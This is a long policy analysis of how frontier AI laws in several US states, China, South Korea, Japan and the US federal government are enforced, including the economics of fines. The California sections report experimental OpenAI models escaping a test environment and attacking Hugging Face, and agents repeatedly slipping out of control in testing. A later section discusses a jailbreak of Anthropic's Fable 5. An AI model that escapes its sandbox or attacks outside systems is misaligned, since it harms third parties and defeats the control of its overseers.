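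The fines do even less to protect safety testing. If the developer skips a month of tests promised in its framework, it gains $100 million and risks a $1 million fine for a first violation. The total could become serious only if a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation, which the text leaves open. Even then, the maximum fines would exceed the gain only at the thirty-fifth violation.

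A court order enforcing the ban on operating would be much harsher than the daily penalty. If New York provided 6 percent of the developer's revenue, or about $4.9 million a day, such an order would cost the developer more in one day than the $1,000 daily penalty would in 13 years. The RAISE Act does not mention court orders to stop operating, and its sanction for breaching the ban is the daily penalty. But the Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could ask a judge to stop a company that openly breached the ban. Banks and insurers regulated by the same department might also hesitate to buy from a company missing from its published list.

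The ban probably matters more than the fines in getting developers to register, but it probably has little effect on how they test their models. A developer could end any breach in an afternoon by filing a form with its owners' names and its contact details. It could then skip the month of testing and still hold a valid statement.

### Disclosure instead of permission

New York requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. A large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework. The statute does not require any official to read the report before the release, and it gives officials no power to delay the release if they find the test results alarming. California's law works the same way.

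California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Legislators returned a year later with SB 53, which would mainly produce information.

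Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. They think disclosure eases this dilemma because it makes companies with the technical expertise produce evidence that can inform later laws. Politics also influenced the choice. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told KQED in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign.

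The evidence argument is a good reason to start with disclosure, but only if the disclosures are true and cover the events that matter. It is a weaker reason to withhold all power to stop a release, because a state could limit that power to cases in which a developer's own tests showed a catastrophic risk.

### A company's own promises as law

Before these laws, a developer that broke its safety framework had broken a public promise. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and failing to comply is itself a violation. The Attorney General has to show that the company did not do something it committed to in its framework, but not that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous.

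The developer's legal obligations therefore depend on how it words its framework. The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights and managing risks from internal use. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that promised a month of testing would break the law by stopping after two weeks, even though a rival that promised one week could comply with half as much testing. Some lawyers will probably advise developers to promise less for this reason.

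A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The hypothetical developer could therefore delete the month of tests from its framework, release the model the next day and justify the change later, within the 30-day limit. A judge might treat an amendment made only to escape one test as a sham, but the text does not forbid it. New York also has no equivalent of the EU's statutory duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which would still bind a company that weakened its framework.

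The ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this, since a company cannot claim to have run tests that it did not. The ban has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers a company's statements but not its compliance with its framework, so a New York developer that honestly misread its own promises would not obviously be excused for breaking them.

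A dispute of this kind arose in California in February 2026, when an AI watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 in releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) called it a potential first test of the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was publicly interpreting a rule it had written itself, and a court could reject that interpretation only if the Attorney General sued.

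### California's first year of enforcement

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (New York will allow three), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

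California has no routine way to check whether a company follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). This narrowing is harmful because the system has no inspectors or auditors, so an engineer who happens to see a colleague cut a test short may be the only person able to report it.

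SB 53's narrow definition of an incident had its first serious consequence in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED found that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. New York's categories closely match California's, so its law, which has a 72-hour deadline, would probably not have required a report either.

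California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

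The older laws have practical advantages because the state can use them whether or not the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. They also let the state ask for an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models or stop some tests. SB 53 gives California officials no power to halt dangerous development, but the Attorney General is now asking a judge to restrict it under general law. The complaint overlaps with SB 53 in substance, since it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.

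The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) asked the company for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are accurate, OpenAI spent weeks withholding most of what the attorney general demanded and had not yet paid any penalty for it. The European Commission could fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for an incomplete answer.

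By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The law was 11 months old, so this alone does not show that officials are unwilling to use it, and the lawsuit suggests that Bonta is willing to confront a frontier developer. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A researcher who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. But in the one major incident so far, the first warning did not come through SB 53, and the state built its case on older law. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to SB 53, conclude that California still needs more capacity for independent evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

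### Outside auditors in Illinois

Illinois has gone further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins (2026) give the date as 7 July. It is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. As in New York, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce them. Rewind 93.5 reported that developers must also file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

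New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The tech lobby also fought the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the effort. Late amendments, some made in response to Anthropic's concerns, clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

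Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. That somewhat overstates what the auditors will do, because they will check a company against its own framework, and a developer with a weak framework can pass. Still, an auditor who can see test logs is much more likely than a journalist to notice that a company skipped a month of promised testing.

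If the hypothetical developer faced an 80 percent chance that an auditor would find the missing tests and the state would then fine it, its expected fine for a first violation would rise to only $800,000, far below its $100 million gain. An audit would deter the developer only through other losses, such as the $400 million in business it might lose if the finding were public. Whether the Illinois audits change behavior may therefore depend far more on how much customers and the press learn about the results than on the $3 million ceiling on fines.

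### The federal challenge

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order relies on cuts to federal broadband funding and on lawsuits, which a Justice Department task force was to bring. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine named the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. A later White House policy framework called on Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development, and several federal bills contain clauses that would do so.

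The order cannot repeal state laws, so companies must comply with them until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The task force could argue in court that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates how companies develop models sold nationwide. The states could answer that their laws require publication and reporting but don't restrict what companies release. The laws give states no power to block a release, which weakens them as oversight but probably makes them easier to defend.

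The three states share definitions and most duties, so the complaint about a patchwork of rules is also weaker here than for other AI laws. A developer that reports within 72 hours and passes an Illinois audit would meet most of the requirements in all three. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) even calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the patchwork could still grow if each new state added its own form, fee and auditor.

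Private companies can sue as well, and xAI has challenged two other state AI laws. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI sued in late 2025 to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. The California case matters more for frontier oversight because it concerns compulsory disclosure. A court refused xAI an injunction, and xAI appealed. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Attorney General Bonta argued in July that the law regulates only commercial speech because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between products. That argument is harder to make for a requirement to publish safety frameworks, since few people choose a chatbot by its developer's threshold for bioweapons risk. If xAI wins on appeal, developers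 will be able to use the ruling to challenge such requirements, though it would help them less against requirements to file confidential incident reports.

New York's law makes some allowance for both threats. Its office may accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict, if the developer sends New York a copy. If a court strikes down one provision, the rest stays in force. The ban on operating without a filing looks most vulnerable because it comes closest to a license. New York could lose that ban and still keep the 72-hour reports, the duty to follow a published framework and the Attorney General's power to sue.

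## China, South Korea and Japan: filing before release, small fines and no fines

The formal rank of a rule has little to do with whether a government can enforce it. Chinese officials routinely keep AI services off the domestic market until they have examined them, which neither the European Commission nor any American state does. They do this under departmental rules, which rank well below a law passed by the national legislature. South Korea and Japan have both passed AI statutes, but the largest fine in South Korea's is about $20,000 and Japan's has no fines.

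### How a service gets onto China's list

A company that offers the Chinese public its own generative AI model must complete a filing (*beian*) with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Filing requires a security self-assessment and ends with an official number. A company whose app only calls a model that has already been filed needs a lighter registration (*dengji*). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval in advance.

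The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The rules define neither phrase, but in practice officials treat every AI service open to the Chinese public as covered, wherever the developer is based. Apple, for instance, completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

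Under China's "dual filing" requirement, a chatbot developer files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, according to a guide from the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). To file the algorithm, the developer fills in an online form and provides a business license, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm and a self-assessment on an official template.

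The second filing takes more work. The developer submits its user agreement, rules for labeling training data, sets of test questions and list of blocked keywords. Local officials then test the model and send the company back to fix problems, sometimes repeatedly. As Pi and colleagues note, no rule explicitly provides for these meetings and tests. Once the developer has its number, it must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. New York's filing, by comparison, mainly covers a developer's owners and contact details.

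In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 set out the testing in a technical document, the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in 2025. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights and inaccuracy.

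The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Filing is accelerating. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so 497 more completed filing in the next ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Beijing officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC publishes the services it has approved, so outsiders cannot work out how many it has rejected.

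### What happens to a service without a filing

The usual consequence is that the service does not launch or disappears from app stores. Pi and colleagues also list fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Some app stores now require a filing number before listing an app. Apps already online must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a customer or a rival can notice if the number is missing.

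In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI, with failure to file or register among its first targets. By July local offices had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including missing labels on AI-generated content and weak filters, so the number of unfiled services is unknown. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store.

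A second phase concentrated on content such as faked disaster footage, impersonation of celebrities and material harmful to children. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported that officials dealt with more than 2,400 further sites and apps. Operators who refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal or closure. Neither announcement gives the size of any fine or mentions a penalty against a leading developer. The July announcement praises several leading developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, for tightening their controls.

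Removing an app deters differently from a fine because the company loses most of what it would have gained by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million by launching a service two months early instead of waiting for its filing. If app stores removed the service after three days, the developer would keep about $5 million and would still need approval from the officials it had just defied. Unfiled services are also much easier to detect than skipped safety tests, because a service has little commercial value unless the public can find it.

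Officials also reward filing, with Shenzhen paying subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm. A company that wants customers and public money in China therefore has strong reasons to file, and the number of filings suggests that many do.

### Catastrophic risk and internal use

China's system is good at controlling who may offer AI to the domestic public and what content their products may produce. Whether it can stop a developer from releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is much less clear. The 2024 technical document includes instructions to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The hypothetical developer that skips a month of testing for severe risks could still receive a filing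 number if its model gave acceptable answers to the 2,000 questions.

Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed filings. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority lack the specialized capacity to evaluate frontier models, while the people who know how to test them often have no authority.

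The filing system is not designed to track how capable models are. By November 2025, DeepSeek had only two entries in the algorithm register. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released the model that made it famous. An official reading that entry would have learned that the company existed, but probably not that it was about to catch up with American developers.

China's filing system leaves out almost all internal use. The Interim Measures for generative AI, the 2023 rules behind the filing duty, exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore run its most capable model in-house for months without filing anything. Officials can call in a company's managers and ask about such use, but this depends on political power, and there is no assurance that they will ask the right questions.

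Chinese policymakers have considered loss of control. A safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A second version a year later, with contributors including Alibaba and Huawei, added a principle of "preventing loss of control". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested it might become a foundation for future policy. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organization Concordia AI, reported a third version in September 2026.

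These frameworks are guidance. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards body's 90-page report on agents, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. It also covers a finalized regulation on AI companions, which bans virtual partners for minors. So the government has been quicker to impose binding rules on companies for a social harm it can already see than for the risk of losing control of a model.

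Some Chinese experts think this order is right. AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank's own tests found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, a much nearer danger. Testing is improving, and AI Safety in China reported that a large state-backed institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. A broader AI law remains some way off. A senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into one, and at least three groups of scholars have drafted model laws.

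### Export controls and open weights

Filing covers services offered inside China, so it does little to control a model that a developer releases for anyone in the world to download. In October 2026 the government proposed using export law instead. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) proposes adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts.

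The new list is a draft, and public comment closed on 15 November. But a registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final list is in force. A company must register with the ministry before it transfers or licenses one of these technologies abroad, or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

Part of the draft has an explicit safety purpose. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson as saying the controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

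The exceptions remove much of the controls' effect on open models. Technology that is already public is exempt, and companies that release restricted technology as open source would automatically get a license almost as soon as they report it. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted Chinese model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). A hacker abroad who wanted help with an attack would therefore lose very little access. The controls would mainly affect the transfer of know-how, such as installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers.

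Before the draft appeared, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft fits that reading because it favors openness for now, but officials could later start refusing the licenses they would grant automatically under it. Thorbecke made a similar point in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), writing that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the flow.

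### South Korea's statute and its $20,000 fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has a stronger legal basis than China's filing rules and, unlike them, imposes duties specifically on the most capable models. Under Article 32, developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure New York and California use, and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people.

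Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea, such as those with annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $700 million) or an average of a million daily users in the country, must appoint a local representative. The representative submits the company's safety results, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. This gives officials someone in the country to question, which matters because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

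The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. These powers are substantial on paper, and the inspections go further than anything in the New York or California laws. But a company faces an administrative fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) if it fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a representative or disobeys a ministry order.

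Breaking the safety duty in Article 32 is not on that list. If the hypothetical developer skipped its month of testing, the ministry would first have to find out, investigate and order it to run the tests. The ministry could fine the developer only if it ignored the order, and the maximum fine would equal about 21 seconds of its revenue. The $100 million the developer saved by skipping the tests would pay for 5,000 such fines. A suspension order is just as weak, because the Act sets the same maximum fine for disobeying it.

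Even these fines are on hold, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. It said that during this time it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. Under that policy, the first fine could come no earlier than late January 2027, so the absence of fines in 2026 is not evidence of how strict the ministry will be. The delay is easy to defend for small companies that must work out which rules apply to them, but harder to defend for the few developers near the threshold, which already publish safety frameworks.

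Besides the fine, the ministry has influence over Korean companies because it runs a program that gives selected domestic developers computing power to build national models. A company hoping to stay in that program is unlikely to ignore an order. The ministry doesn't have this influence over OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Japan's statute without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September, has no compute threshold, no filing duty and no fines. Its main purpose is to encourage the development and use of AI, under a headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no consequences for refusing.

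The government can ask questions, give guidance and publish what it learns. Article 16 directs it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to advise companies based on its findings. Officials have indicated that they could name a company that behaved especially badly. Penalties have to come from other laws, such as the criminal code or the privacy and copyright statutes.

Guidance of this kind has a long history in Japan, where companies often follow a ministry's advice because they will need its goodwill later. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company unfavorably for declining to follow guidance. A domestic company may still comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry, but a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less reason to do so.

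In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after the chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. X restricted the image feature that month. Several other governments, some with the power to fine X, were pressing it at the same time, so Japan's request may have made little difference on its own.

Publicity could still cost a company more than South Korea's fine. Suppose Japan provided 5 percent of the hypothetical developer's revenue, or $1.5 billion a year, and a public finding of reckless testing drove away a tenth of its customers there. The developer would lose $150 million, which is 7,500 times the Korean maximum and more than it gained by skipping the tests. It would comply if it thought such a finding was more than about 67 percent likely. But Japan has no inspectors with a right to see the developer's test logs, so the government would probably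 learn of the missing tests only if an employee, a journalist or the developer reported them.

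## United States: voluntary pre-release access and the export-control order against Anthropic

No federal statute requires American AI developers to show a model to officials before releasing it. Yet in June 2026 the federal government used export-control law to get Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide within hours. No authority has done this under the EU, California or South Korean laws. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that called for voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

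### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests commercial AI models for the federal government. It gets the models through agreements with the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

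The agreements let officials evaluate a model before and after its public release and carry out other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can see abilities that the public version would hide. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The EU's AI Office, which can compel access, had announced no evaluations by early December.

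NIST mentions no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating. CAISI can point out a problem, but the developer decides whether to fix it. The government also couldn't easily replace a broken agreement with an order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order cannot create new duties or penalties unless a statute already gives the president that power. Officials therefore can't make a company hand over a model unless they invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A developer that left would break no law, though it would lose the government's help with testing and some goodwill in Washington.

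The public may learn little from the tests. De Mooy reports that in June the administration directed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

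Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development will count as covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom it chooses jointly with the government. Some press reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define the trusted partners or limit how long a model may stay with them. A developer and the government could therefore keep a model from the public for a year and still comply with the order.

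An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump pulled it hours before a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it would slow American firms competing with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The final version also added Section 3(c), under which nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

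This clause protects developers less than it appears to. It limits only what officials can do under Section 3, while Section 5 preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws. Under Section 5, the order also gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that believed officials were running a licensing system anyway would have to show that they had broken some other law.

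The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map* defends this focus by arguing that hacking is relatively easy to test. Testers can check whether a vulnerability exists and whether the model exploited it, but experts disagree about how to measure a model's help with a bioweapon.

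The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether the agencies can do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff. The Treasury, another of the lead agencies, understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks.

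The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether the benchmark covers their model, because it is secret. A company can compare a planned training run with the EU's or New York's compute threshold before spending any money, but under the American order it has to ask whether its model is covered. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, since their governments may object to their giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

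Officials finished the framework in early August and decided to keep it secret too. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires a high-security environment and detailed access logs. If these limits apply to the developer's own staff, they would regulate internal use, which most AI law barely covers.

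According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not released the framework in mid-October. Semafor's milder explanation for the secrecy is that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because officials had already held back models from two companies by August.

### Nineteen days offline

The first of those companies was Anthropic, which had recently released Fable 5, the public version of its more capable model Mythos 5. Fable has reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, according to the America First Policy Institute (2026). In the weeks before its launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*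 (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of tasks it should refuse.

Another company, reportedly Amazon, then showed officials a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts of how serious it was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and turned up a few minor known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, which leaves outsiders little basis for judging between the two accounts.

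At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report.

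The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to block Fable for Americans as well. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. The official's comment makes that reading plausible, although officials could also have wanted to restrict foreign access.

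On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. He wrote in his letter that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after a shutdown that De Mooy counts as nineteen days.

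OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release its GPT-5.6 models publicly on 26 June. It showed the government its plans and, at officials' request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. A week later, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies got access to new frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which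 reprints the CNBC story.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation required for a new regulation. The government has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), applying them to AI models, and to providing access to models, is unprecedented.

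One of the rules that Lutnick cited fits the case poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter restricted every foreign national, so even a Canadian hospital needed a license. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits better, but it applies only if Anthropic was exporting something.

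Whether access to a model counts as an export depends on what the user receives. Model weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Sending weights abroad would be an export, and showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a "deemed export", which the rules treat as a shipment to the engineer's home country. But ordinary customers send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get back answers, and never receive the weights.

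The government could argue that the model's answers are controlled technology. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of a model's answers. The argument would support controls on dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for a ban on all foreign use, which also blocks harmless uses such as editing a letter. To justify the ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which the two sides dispute.

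A broader theory treats any access to a running model as a release of its technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access alone is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

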